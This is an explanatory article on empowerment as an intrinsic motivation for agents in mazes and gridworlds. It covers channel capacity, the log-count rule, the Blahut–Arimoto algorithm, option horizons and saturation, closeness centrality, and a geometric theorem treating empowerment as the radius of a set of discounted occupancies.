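# Empowerment-driven navigation and trap avoidance in mazes and gridworlds

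## What is empowerment, and how does an agent in a grid act on it?

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its own future. Each situation gets a score, in bits, that rises with the number of different outcomes the agent can reliably bring about with its next few actions. In this literature, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program. Researchers use empowerment as an intrinsic motivation, a drive that comes from the agent's own abilities in its world and not from an outside goal or reward.

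Much of what researchers know about empowerment comes from mazes and other small grid worlds, because a computer can calculate the empowerment of every position in them exactly. Agents that seek high empowerment there tend to favour junctions and central cells and to leave dead ends, and some avoid pushing a box to where they cannot recover it. How far this apparent foresight is real depends on how empowerment is calculated, particularly on how many steps ahead the experimenter sets the calculation to look.

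### Grid worlds and the root in board games

A grid world is a board of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. A state is a complete description of the situation at a given moment. In a bare maze, the state is just the agent's position. If the maze holds a movable box, the state also includes the box's position, and the number of possible states grows quickly. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, use a standard example in which a taxi on a 5 × 5 board collects and delivers a passenger. The taxi can be in any of 25 cells, the passenger can be in the taxi or at one of four stops, and the destination can be any of the four stops, which makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states.

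The agent can usually step north, south, east or west, and in many studies it can also stay where it is. The world's transition rules determine which states can follow each action and how likely each one is. Without noise, every action has exactly one result, and a step into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Noise makes the result vary, as with the taxi, which has a 20 per cent chance of moving at random.

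A conventional agent needs a utility function, a rule that scores situations by how desirable they are, and somebody has to write a new one for each task. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, while looking for a single function that would suit any agent in any environment. They drew partly on board games such as Othello, where mobility is the number of moves open to a player and more is better, other things being equal. They argued that money and social status are similar because they widen the range of things their holder could do, and summarized the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

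An agent's control is better measured by the number of outcomes it can produce at will and tell apart than by the number of moves it has. As Klyubin and colleagues point out, an agent with a hundred actions that all have the same perceptible result has no control, while an agent that can reliably force the world into two distinguishable states can choose between two outcomes. Information theory, the mathematics Claude Shannon developed for communication, provides a way to count such outcomes even when the results of actions are partly random.

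### Empowerment as channel capacity

Suppose an observer sees only the state in which the agent ends up and tries to work out which actions led there. Mutual information is the average amount, in bits, that the end state reveals about the actions. If the agent picks at random among eight action sequences and each leads to a different state, the end state gives the sequence away completely, and the mutual information is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If all eight lead to the same state, it is zero. In symbols,

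$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

where H stands for entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity. The first term is the uncertainty about the end state before anyone knows the actions. The second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, which is pure noise. The difference is large when end states vary widely and the agent's choices, rather than chance, account for the variation.

Mutual information depends on how often the agent uses each action, so it can understate the agent's control over where it ends up. Jung and colleagues describe an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent uses all of them equally often, it nearly always ends up in the same state, and the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. If it uses the last action half of the time, the mutual information rises to 1 bit, the right value for a choice between two outcomes.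 Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any probability distribution over the actions can give.

Empowerment is the channel capacity from the agent's next n actions to the state that follows them. For an agent that starts in state s,

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;\, S_{t+n} \mid S_t = s)$$

Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions, where n is the option horizon, Sₜ₊ₙ is the state after the last action, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on such sequences. Only the end state counts, so a ten-step tour through four rooms that returns to its starting cell adds no more to empowerment than standing still for ten steps. The original definition uses the agent's sensor reading instead of the state, which is equivalent if the agent perceives the whole state.

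### The log-count rule

Without noise, each action sequence has one certain result, so the second entropy term is zero and only the entropy of the end state remains. That entropy is greatest when all possible end states are equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can be in after n steps (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013, *Empowerment*). These states form the agent's reachable set.

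The agent can always make the end states equally likely by choosing each action sequence with a probability inversely proportional to the number of sequences that end in the same state, as Mohamed and Rezende (2015) derive in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Choosing all sequences equally often would make some end states more likely than others, because many more sequences lead to them.

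An endless open grid with a "stay" action gives the simplest worked case. After n steps the agent can be in any cell that lies n or fewer moves away. One cell lies at distance zero, and 4k cells lie at each larger distance k, so the total is

$$1 + 4(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = 2n^2 + 2n + 1$$

That makes 5 cells for one step, 13 for two and 61 for five. The five-step score is therefore log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits, the value that Klyubin and colleagues report. For ten steps it is log₂ 221, about 7.79 bits. Doubling the horizon more than triples the number of cells but adds less than two bits. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) likewise notes that in a uniform grid the score grows only logarithmically with n. Every cell of the open grid has the same score, so an agent that seeks high scores prefers one cell to another only when walls, objects or hazards make the counts differ.

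Without the "stay" action, the agent moves to a square of the opposite colour at every step, as if on a chessboard, so after five steps it can occupy only 36 cells of the open grid, a score of 5.17 bits. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv use this four-action version in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, so their scores are not directly comparable with those from the five-action version.

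An agent in a state it can never leave can reach only that state, so the trap's empowerment score is log₂ 1 = 0, the lowest possible. When the agent is outside the trap but can reach it, however, the trap counts as a reachable end state like any other.

### How to compute the score

In a world without noise, a program can list the states an agent can reach in n steps. It starts with a list containing only the current state. In each of n rounds, it applies every action to every state on the list and makes a new list of the results, without duplicates. The agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states on the final list.

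Striking out duplicates greatly reduces the work. With five actions there are 5ⁿ sequences of length n, which is 3,125 for length five and almost ten million for length ten. In the open grid these sequences end in only 61 and 221 cells, because the order of the moves doesn't affect the destination and steps in opposite directions cancel. The round-by-round listing needs 3,350 look-ups for ten steps. Anthony and colleagues use a similar method, storing only one sequence for each reachable state, so the work grows with the number of states rather than the number of sequences.

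The saving depends on many sequences ending in the same place. If paths branch and never rejoin, each sequence has its own end state, so there is no saving. Movable objects also reduce the saving, because each arrangement of them is a separate state.

With noise a list is not enough, because the end states of different sequences overlap and some are likelier than others. The usual method is then the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, after Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto, who both published it in 1972. It finds the best distribution over action sequences by repeated correction:

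1. Give every sequence the same probability.
2. For each sequence i, compute how far its distribution of end states departs from the average distribution over all sequences at their current probabilities:

$$d_i = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a_i)\, \ln \frac{p(s' \mid s, a_i)}{\sum_j p_j\, p(s' \mid s, a_j)}$$

3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by exp(dᵢ), then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one.
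4. Recompute the departures and take their average, weighted by the new probabilities, as the estimate of the score. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate hardly changes, and divide by ln 2 to obtain bits.

The algorithm shifts probability from sequences that duplicate one another to sequences with distinctive results. In the example with 100 actions, the odd action starts with a probability of 1 in 100. Its departure is ln 100, so step 3 multiplies its probability by 100 while the other 99 barely change, and after rescaling its probability is one half. One round is enough in this example, but in noisy worlds the algorithm approaches the answer gradually, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds.

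Jung and colleagues also work through a small noisy world with two actions and three states, the third of which is inescapable. They express the results as an effective number of outcomes, which is 2 for the second state at one step. If the agent uses all action sequences equally often, this number falls to 1.14 at five steps, because a large share of the 32 sequences end in the inescapable state. But the capacity stays at 2 for every horizon they tried. Empowerment therefore reflects the best use an agent could make of a state, even if most of the things it might do there would end badly.

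The algorithm has to handle every sequence. Mohamed and Rezende give its computational complexity as the number of sequences times the square of the number of states. It is still used for small problems. For example, the tabular agent in *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), which keeps an explicit table of states, computes one-step empowerment with it. For large worlds, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) replace exact calculation with learned estimates in *Scaling Empowered Agents*.

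### Open-loop and closed-loop scores

The definition above is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes each action sequence in advance and doesn't adjust it along the way. A closed-loop score lets later actions depend on what the agent observes. The closed-loop score is at least as high because the agent can correct for noise, such as a gust that pushes it one cell sideways. Without noise the two scores are equal, since an agent that knows the rules can predict every observation.

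Salge and colleagues expected closed-loop empowerment, where the agent can react as it goes, to take much more computation than open-loop empowerment, where it commits to a sequence of actions in advance. They also expected little difference between the two in most scenarios. Most grid studies up to that time are open-loop, but recent theory has moved towards closed-loop versions. In *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026), Ji, Levine and colleagues replace action sequences with skills, each a complete rule for reacting to whatever state the agent meets, and replace the fixed end point with a random stopping time. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) scores the whole trajectory instead of the end state, and lets each action depend on everything that has happened before it.

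### From a score to a way of acting

An agent needs a rule for choosing actions based on the empowerment of each state. The empowerment calculation also produces a distribution over action sequences, but Salge and colleagues warn that this describes how the agent could affect the world, not how an empowerment-driven agent acts. In a maze without noise, an agent that followed the distribution would end up in every reachable cell equally often, including blind alleys. Ji and colleagues make the same distinction between potential empowerment, which is the most control available from a state, and effective empowerment, which is the control that a particular set of behaviours actually exerts. On a hill that is easier to descend than to climb, an agent that seeks potential empowerment goes to the top and stays there, while one that maximises effective empowerment runs down the slopes in many directions.

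The phrase "maximising empowerment" is slightly loose, because empowerment is already a maximum. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the phrase to mean training a policy (a rule for choosing actions) both to approach the capacity and to visit states where the capacity is high. The studies of grids and similar small problems have turned empowerment scores into actions in three main ways.

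Greedy stepping is the simplest. The agent considers each available action, looks up the score of the state that would follow, and takes the action with the highest score, or the highest average score if the result is uncertain:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, \mathfrak{E}_n(s')$$

The agent then repeats the procedure from its new position. Klyubin and colleagues used this method to control a simulated cart and pole in their 2008 paper, and Mohamed and Rezende used it in their rooms and mazes. A greedy agent moves to the nearest local maximum of the score and stops there, even if it could reach a higher one by first passing through lower-scoring positions.

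Discounted planning removes that limitation. The agent treats the score as a reward that it collects at every step and looks for the policy π with the largest expected total:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, \mathfrak{E}(s_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later scores. At γ = 0.9, a score ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its value. Standard planning algorithms solve the problem. Both *The Geometry of Empowerment* and *Scaling Empowered Agents* define the empowerment-seeking agent this way. The agent will cross a low-scoring region if the scores beyond it are high enough and near enough.

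Sequence selection works differently, because it ranks plans where the other methods rank states. Anthony and colleagues split the capacity into the contributions of individual action sequences:

$$I(a; S) = p(a) \sum_{s} p(s \mid a)\, \log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a)}{p(s)}$$

The contributions of the action sequences add up to the full empowerment score. With two steps and four actions in an open grid, 16 sequences end in nine cells, so the score is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and each cell accounts for about 0.35 bits. North-north is the only sequence that reaches its cell, so it contributes the whole 0.35. North-east and east-north lead to the same cell and contribute 0.18 each if the credit is split equally. On the same basis, the four sequences that return to the start contribute 0.09 each. The agent keeps the few sequences that contribute most and carries out one of them.

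Awkwardly, this ranking favours end states that only one sequence can reach, such as the blind end of a corridor exactly n steps away. Anthony and colleagues saw this preference when they cut 4,096 six-step sequences down to four, and they wrote that it "may or may not be desirable." Their soft-horizon method addresses it by forecasting the options that would remain after the sequence ends.

### Option horizon and planning depth

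Two numbers determine how far ahead such an agent looks. The option horizon is the number of steps over which the calculation counts outcomes when it scores a state. Planning depth is the number of moves ahead the agent considers when it uses those scores to choose an action. Klyubin and colleagues distinguish the two in their cart and pole example. The controller looks one step ahead at states with ten-step scores, so it has a time horizon of "1+10 steps" and no overarching plan.

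A corridor shows how the option horizon differs from the planning depth. An agent with a "stay" action stands in a long passage, one cell wide, that opens through the middle of a wall into a large hall six cells away. With an option horizon of two steps, the agent could reach five cells from its own cell or from either neighbouring cell, so the scores are equal and a greedy agent has no reason to move. One way to send it to the hall is to keep the option horizon at two and let the agent plan. It loses nothing by walking along the corridor and gains once it arrives, so any discount factor above zero is enough. The other way is to keep the planning depth at one and raise the option horizon to ten. The agent could then reach 41 cells from its own cell and 51 from the next cell towards the hall, so a greedy agent steps forward. The path is the same in both cases, so an observer could not tell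 from it which setting produced the walk.

Published studies combine the two numbers in quite different ways.

| Study | Option horizon | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Klyubin and colleagues, cart and pole | 10 steps | Greedy, one step ahead |
| Jung and colleagues, pendulum | 3 steps | Greedy, one step ahead |
| Mohamed and Rezende, rooms and mazes | 5 steps | Greedy, one step ahead |
| Anthony and colleagues, box-pushing | 4 steps, plus a forecast over 3 more | Selects whole 4-step sequences |

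*A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya, 2019) describes a grid experiment in which the agent, unlike the greedy controllers, plans far ahead. Its option horizon is a single step, and it looks ahead only through a discounted sum of one-step information. Cells from which the agent could reach many others still had high values, while cells near corners and dead ends had low ones. Long planning can evidently replace a long option horizon, at least in a small grid.

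The definition of empowerment does not specify the number of steps, n. Jung and colleagues state that for each experiment they "informally determined the minimum time horizon" that produced the desired effect. The discounted formulation of Ji and colleagues has no step count, but the experimenter must still choose a discount factor, which sets the timescale over which outcomes count. The same factor also weights future scores in the plan, so changing it changes both the option horizon and the planning depth.

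## Which places in a maze score highest?

In a maze without noise, the log-count rule gives the highest scores to places with the most cells within n steps, typically junctions and cells near the middle. The exact ranking depends on the option horizon, as a maze of ten cells can show.

### A T-junction worked by hand

Suppose a maze of ten cells consists of a junction and three dead-end corridors leading from it, each three cells long. The agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. The table gives the number of cells it can reach from each kind of starting cell, with the score in bits in brackets.

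| Starting cell | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 2 (1.00) | 3 (1.58) | 4 (2.00) |
| Middle of a corridor | 3 (1.58) | 4 (2.00) | 6 (2.58) |
| Corridor cell next to the junction | 3 (1.58) | 6 (2.58) | 8 (3.00) |
| Junction | 4 (2.00) | 7 (2.81) | 10 (3.32) |

Each extra step lets the agent reach one more cell from the dead end, where there is only one way to go, and three more from the junction, one in each corridor. The corridor cells fall in between, and the number of cells reachable from them rises faster once the agent has enough steps to get past the junction into the other two corridors.

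At one step the two corridor cells tie, because a one-step score depends only on the walls around the cell. A greedy agent with this horizon would leave the dead end, move one cell along the corridor and stop there. At two steps the number of reachable cells rises steadily from the dead end to the junction (3, 4, 6 and 7 cells), so a greedy agent with a two-step horizon would walk to the junction and stay there.

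### The 10 × 10 maze

Klyubin and colleagues published the first empowerment maps of a maze in 2005. Their maze has 100 cells, with thin walls between some neighbouring cells, and the agent has five actions, including staying put. They scored every cell at four horizons and reported the lowest and highest scores at each horizon. The cell counts below follow from the log-count rule.

| Option horizon | Lowest score | Cells reached | Highest score | Cells reached |
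|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 bit | 2 | 2.32 bits | 5 |
| 2 steps | 1.58 bits | 3 | 3.70 bits | 13 |
| 5 steps | 3.46 bits | 11 | 5.52 bits | 46 |
| 10 steps | 4.50 bits | about 23 | 6.41 bits | 85 |

One count is approximate because no whole number of cells gives 4.50 bits; 22 cells would give 4.46 bits and 23 would give 4.52.

At one step, a dead end offers two outcomes (stay or go back) and an open crossing offers five. Salge and colleagues point out that such a score is not very informative, because an agent in a tiny room with walls one step away scores the same as an agent in an open field.

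In two steps, an agent starting from the best cell can reach 13 cells, as many as in an open grid. From the worst cell it can reach only three, as at the dead end of the T-junction. In five steps, it can reach 11 cells from the worst cell. An agent at the blind end of a long corridor without branches would reach only six, so even the worst cell in this maze has a branch nearby. In ten steps, the agent can reach 85 of the 100 cells from the best cell, but only about a quarter of them from the worst.

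Klyubin and colleagues mapped which cells score high but did not run an agent through the maze, so their maps don't show whether a greedy agent would find the best cell. It could stop at a minor junction near its start. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in maps that a program learned from recorded movements, with peaks at a maze's two corridor junctions and low scores in its dead ends and corners.

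### Scores and average distance

An agent that may have to go anywhere in a maze does best to wait in the cell with the shortest average distance to all the others. Klyubin and colleagues computed this average for each cell and plotted it against the cell's ten-step score. The averages ranged from roughly 6 to 16 steps, and cells with shorter averages tended to score higher. The researchers described the two quantities as "roughly anti-correlated" but gave no coefficient.

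The score agrees with the average even though the average takes in every cell of the maze and the score ignores everything more than ten steps away. From the best cell, however, the agent can reach 85 per cent of the 100-cell maze in ten steps, so for well-placed cells the count and the average summarise nearly the same set of distances. The comparison is more informative for badly placed cells, where the agent reaches far less of the maze. It covers only one maze and one horizon.

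Klyubin and colleagues did not expect empowerment and average distance to agree everywhere. Adding a predator to the maze would leave the distances between cells unchanged but lower the empowerment of cells from which it cut off many routes. An agent that had been eaten would get the same result from every action, so its empowerment would be zero.

### Closeness centrality in two larger worlds

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *On Preferred States of Agents*, tested the link on a much larger scale. They treated each world as a graph, in which every node is a complete state and every connection is an action that leads from one state to another. Graph theorists have several measures of how central a node is. The researchers chose closeness centrality, which is high for a node whose shortest paths to all other nodes are short on average. For a node vᵢ in a graph of g nodes,

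$$C(v_i) = \frac{g-1}{\sum_{j \neq i} d(v_i, v_j)}$$

where d is the number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes. The value is one divided by the average distance. In the T-junction, the distances from the junction to the other nine cells add up to 18, so its closeness is 9/18 = 0.50. The three kinds of cell along a corridor have values of 0.41, 0.32 and 0.25, with the dead end last. Scores at two or three steps put the cells in the same order.

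Closeness centrality depends on the distances to all nodes, so computing it requires a complete map of the world, while the log-count rule needs only the nodes within n steps.

Anthony and colleagues first used an infinite open grid with one box that the agent could push. Closeness centrality is undefined in an infinite world, so they placed the agent on top of the box and followed every possible sequence of 30 actions, which gave a finite graph of 419,121 states. They calculated the closeness of every state in this graph. They then calculated the agent's empowerment, at horizons of three, five and seven steps, only for the states in which the box was still in its original place.

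Within reach of the box, empowerment and closeness rose together, and Anthony and colleagues reported a "very strong correlation", again based on plots and without a coefficient. (The section on boxes covers why scores are higher around a box that the agent can push.) Beyond that reach, empowerment was flat even though closeness still varied. They called this the horizon effect. An agent that cannot get to the box in n steps has the same options as an agent in an empty grid, so by the open-grid formula its empowerment is 4.64 bits at three steps, 5.93 at five and 6.82 at seven, wherever it stands.

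The score was flat across most of the world. The agent has 1,861 possible positions within 30 steps of the centre, but only 25 of them lie within three steps of the box, 61 within five and 113 within seven. Even at the longest horizon, the score could differ from its empty-space value at no more than 6 per cent of the positions. The strong correlation holds inside that area.

The finite cut-off also complicates the result. To check its effect, the researchers built smaller graphs from 20 and 25 steps and found that the closeness values of the shared states were nearly proportional across the three sizes. But all three graphs are centred on the box. If the same shape were cut from an empty grid, the middle would still have the highest closeness, because it is nearest to everything in the cut-out. Some of the agreement near the box may therefore come from how they cut the graph, and comparing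 graphs with the same centre can't show how much.

Anthony and colleagues' second world was an abstract graph with no geometry. It was scale-free, meaning that a few nodes have very many connections and most have few, as on the World Wide Web. They started with three linked nodes and added others one at a time until there were 400,000. They gave each new node three connections, favoring nodes that already had many. They then compared closeness with empowerment at every horizon from two to seven steps.

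Among the most central nodes, two-step scores matched closeness well, and three-step scores matched it even better. The match worsened for these nodes at longer horizons because no score in this graph can exceed log₂ 400,000, or 18.6 bits. The best-connected nodes approached that limit first, after which the score could no longer rank them.

Seven steps was therefore too short a horizon for most of the box world and too long for the scale-free graph, although both had around 400,000 states, because the distances between states differ. According to *Average path length in random networks*, the average distance in scale-free graphs of this type grows only as ln N / ln ln N, where N is the number of nodes. This is about 5 for 400,000 nodes, though a scaling law only roughly estimates the actual distance. In an open square grid with the same number of cells, the average distance would be about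 420 steps.

Anthony and colleagues used centrality as a "sanity check" on empowerment, and they expected a version of centrality restricted to nearby nodes to correlate with the global version in much the same way. Their result is good evidence that counting nearby states can reveal well-connected places, but not that empowerment does this better than other local counts. As in the maze study, they scored states but did not let an agent use the scores to choose its moves. The result also covers only two worlds, and a link was not proved in general until Ji and colleagues did so in 2026.

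### Horizons that are too short or too long

*A Systematic Framework and Characterization of Influence-Based Network Centrality* (2018) describes a graph measure that helps explain both failures. Sphere-of-influence centrality is the number of nodes within a set distance of a given node, and the empowerment score is the logarithm of that number. At a distance of one, it reflects only how many neighbours a node has. At the largest distances, it counts every reachable node, so it is the same for every cell in a connected maze. Useful differences between distant parts of a maze appear only at horizons between these extremes.

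When the horizon is short, the empowerment score doesn't reflect what lies just outside the agent's reach. Klyubin and colleagues (2008) describe the score jumping once the horizon is long enough to take in something new, such as a movable object.

At long horizons, empowerment saturates, meaning that differences between states disappear because the agent can reach nearly everything from everywhere. In the T-junction, saturation starts at the best cell, the junction, from which the agent can reach all ten cells in three steps. It needs four steps from the neighbouring cells, five from the middle corridor cells and six from the dead ends. At horizons of six steps or more, every cell scores 3.32 bits, so a greedy agent gains nothing by leaving a dead end.

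The 10 × 10 maze begins to show the same process. The gap between its best and worst cells is 1.32 bits at one step, widens to 2.12 at two, then narrows to 2.06 at five and 1.91 at ten. Salge and colleagues consider a horizon of 100 steps, at which the agent can reach every cell from any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. For any connected maze of 100 cells, 99 steps are enough, since a shortest path never visits a cell twice, and most mazes would reach that point much sooner.

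Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after the gods of the Trojan War, who were so powerful that they could interact meaningfully only through human fighters. They add that unlimited perception has the same effect as unlimited reach. If an agent could sense every action it had taken, each action sequence would count as a separate outcome. With five possible actions at each of five steps, every cell would score log₂ 3,125, or 11.6 bits, regardless of the walls.

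Saturation has practical costs when researchers use the scores to train agents. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, mapped a grid world at 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps and found the last map mostly uniform. They first trained agents to seek high scores and then trained them to reach particular goal cells. Agents learned the second task more slowly if the horizon in the first stage had been too short or too long. Their remedy was to add up the scores for many horizons, with less weight on the longer ones:

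$$\mathfrak{E}_{\lambda}(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{H} \lambda^{k}\, \mathfrak{E}_{k+1}(s)$$

Here H is the length of a training episode and λ is a discount factor, which the researchers set to 0.95. The long-horizon terms are nearly equal for all cells, so the short-horizon terms mostly determine the ranking. The results depended heavily on n when they used a single horizon, but very little on λ when they used the sum.

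Anthony and colleagues had suggested a simpler approach in 2008, starting with the smallest n and raising it by one until differences appear, or else exploring at random. They also conjectured that each world has its own value of n that balances the two failures. Raising n gradually works in the T-junction, where an agent in the middle of a corridor finds no better neighbour with n = 1 but finds one with n = 2. It also tends to avoid saturation because it stops early.

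They did not test the rule, however, and it has an obvious weakness. The agent acts on the nearest difference in score, even if a larger one lies further away. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a one-cell alcove off the passage two steps to its left and a large hall six steps to its right. With a one-step lookahead, its options score the same. With a two-step lookahead, the cell on its left scores higher because the agent could get into the alcove from there, so the agent turns left, away from the hall.

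## Why do well-connected places score high, and when does the link fail?

The maze study of 2005 and the graph study of 2008 linked empowerment to centrality only by plotting one against the other. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues proved that a state's empowerment equals the size of the set of futures open to the agent from that state, under a particular measure of size. They also proved that a high score guarantees the agent some ability to cope with tasks it learns about later, but they found cases where that guarantee is worthless.

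### Discounted occupancy

The random stopping time in their version of empowerment depends on the discount factor γ. Before every step, including the first, the agent stops with probability 1 − γ. The discounted state occupancy of a behaviour is the probability of stopping in each state:

$$p(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t = s)$$

The agent takes γ/(1 − γ) steps on average before it stops, which is 1 step at γ = 0.5, 19 at 0.95 and 99 at 0.99. Cells therefore count for gradually less the farther away they are, with no fixed cutoff distance.

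An agent starts in the middle of a three-cell corridor, with γ = 0.5. If it never moves, it always stops in the middle, so its occupancy of the left, middle and right cells is (0, 1, 0). If it walks left and stays there, half the time it stops in the middle and half the time on the left, which gives (½, ½, 0). Walking right and staying there gives (0, ½, ½).

We can draw each occupancy as a point. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between two behaviours, the resulting occupancy lies on the straight line between their points, so the points for all possible behaviours fill a flat-sided shape. When the agent starts in the middle of the corridor, this shape is a triangle whose corners are the three occupancies above.

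In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) had used this picture to study agents that learn skills without reward. They showed that every corner represents the best behaviour for some reward. Ji and colleagues drew a separate shape for each starting state and compared the shapes' sizes.

### Empowerment as a radius

To measure size they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as the second becomes a worse prediction of the first:

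$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\,\log_2\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

Now look for the single distribution q whose divergence from the furthest behaviour is as small as possible. The problem resembles siting a fire station so that the most remote house is as near as it can be. The best q is the centre of the shape, and the divergence from the furthest behaviour to it is the radius. Ji and colleagues proved that this radius is the empowerment of the starting state s:

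$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \min_{q}\;\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s)} D(p\,\|\,q)$$

where 𝒫(s) is the set of occupancies the agent can produce from s.

The proof uses a standard result about channel capacity. The mutual information between behaviours and stopping states equals the average divergence of the behaviours in use from their own average occupancy. The average divergence from any other point is larger. The largest divergence from any point is at least as large as the average, so the radius cannot be smaller than the empowerment.

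For the other direction, suppose the agent mixes its behaviours in the best way. If some behaviour lay further from the average than the empowerment value, the agent could raise the mutual information by using it a little more, which contradicts the assumption. So no behaviour lies further out, and those in use lie at exactly that distance. A blend of two behaviours is always nearer to the average than the further of the two, so the agent uses only corners.

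The log-count rule is a special case. With a fixed number of steps and no noise, each action sequence always takes the agent to the same one of N cells. The centre is the uniform distribution over those cells, and each sequence's outcome diverges from it by log₂ N bits. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) applies the same geometry to the state after n steps, and again only corners receive any weight.

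In the corridor, the centre for an agent starting in the middle is (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Staying put has a divergence of log₂ 3/2, or 0.585 bits. Going left has

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/6} + \tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{2/3} = 0.585$$

and going right has the same by symmetry, so the middle cell scores 0.585 bits. From the left end, the agent can stay, go to the middle or go to the far end, with occupancies (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (½, ¼, ¼). Their centre is (16/21, 4/21, 1/21), and the radius is log₂ 21/16, or 0.392 bits.

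In this corridor, the agent's own cell counts as 1, a cell one step away as 1/4 and a cell two steps away as 1/16. The score is the logarithm of the total. The middle scores higher because both other cells are one step away, giving a total of 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, compared with 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 21/16 for an end. At γ = 0.95, each step of distance multiplies a cell's weight by about 0.81 instead of 0.25. The scores rise to 1.39 bits for the middle and 1.30 for an end, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.19 to 0.09. As γ approaches 1, both scores approach log₂ 3, so they saturate here too, but more smoothly than with a fixed horizon.

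The centre in the theorem is a distribution over futures, not a location on the map. A high score means that the agent's possible futures differ widely from one another. Closeness centrality instead depends on the plain average of distances. Near cells dominate the empowerment score when γ is small, so the two measures can rank places differently, which is consistent with the theorem.

### Time saved by committing to one behaviour

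Ji and colleagues also rewrote the score in terms of time. Suppose the agent in the middle of the corridor has to stop in the left cell, and restarts from the middle until it succeeds. If it picks one of its three behaviours at random on each attempt, it stops there one time in six, so it needs an average of six attempts, compared with two if it always chooses to go left.

The saving is a factor of three, or 1.58 bits. But half of the leftward attempts stop in the middle cell, and for that outcome commitment is a handicap. It takes two attempts on average where the random mixture takes one and a half, a loss of 0.42 bits. The average of the two is 0.585 bits, the score of the middle cell again. In general,

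$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{\text{mean attempts with a random skill}}{\text{mean attempts with the chosen skill}}\right]$$

where the average is over skills and the states in which they end, and the maximum is over sets of skills and how often the agent uses each. The unit is whole attempts, each from the same starting state, and not steps. A companion result covers one unbroken journey in which the agent picks a new skill at each random stop.

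The formula suggests why a doorway should score high. From a doorway, an agent that picks a behaviour at random will often enter the wrong room, while an agent that commits to a room goes straight there. From deep inside one room, all the behaviours that lead to the other room begin with the same walk to the door. The agent may stop anywhere along that walk, so the behaviours' occupancies overlap and the behaviour it chose is harder to infer from the end state.

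Ji and colleagues titled this lemma "Bottleneck states are high potential empowerment states," but the lemma proves less than that. Its equation holds for every state, including dead ends, so it alone cannot show that doorways score higher than other places. The evidence for that comes from their grids.

### Doors, rooms and a key

The first grid was an open 5 × 5 room without noise. The agent could move in four directions or stay, and γ was 0.95. There were far too many corners to list, so the researchers drew 500 random rewards for each starting cell, solved for the best behaviour under each, and ran the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on the results. Sampling this way can only underestimate a score. The central cell scored highest, and an agent trained with these scores as rewards walked there and stayed.

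They then added walls to an 8 × 8 grid, leaving a narrow opening in the middle in one layout and at a corner in the other. The opening's score depended on the discount factor.

| Discount factor | Opening in the middle | Opening at a corner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Peak at the opening | Peaks in the middle of each half |
| 0.95 | Peak at the opening | Peak at the opening |

Whether an opening in the corner scores high depends on γ, which the experimenter chooses. At γ = 0.5 the agent takes only one step on average, so the score mostly reflects the immediate surroundings. The edge of the grid probably lowers the corner opening's score, because it leaves the agent fewer cells nearby. At γ = 0.95 the agent takes 19 steps on average, enough to get well into either half of the grid, and the opening scores highest even in the corner.

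Jung and colleagues had earlier used "gateways" for places that give access to otherwise inaccessible regions, and noted that an agent usually detects them only within its action horizon. In their taxi world, for example, scores with a three-step horizon ranged from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits and were generally high in the centre and low in the corners. But a waiting passenger raised the score of the stop and of cells up to two steps away, because from those cells the taxi could drive to the stop and still have one action left for the pick-up.

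A third experiment by Ji and colleagues separates access from position more clearly. The agent starts at the bottom of a hallway in a 5 × 5 grid with walls. A key lies at the top of the hallway, and the agent can pick it up or put it down only there. The agent needs the key to enter certain parts of the grid. It walks up the hallway past the central square, picks up the key, then returns to the central square and stays there.

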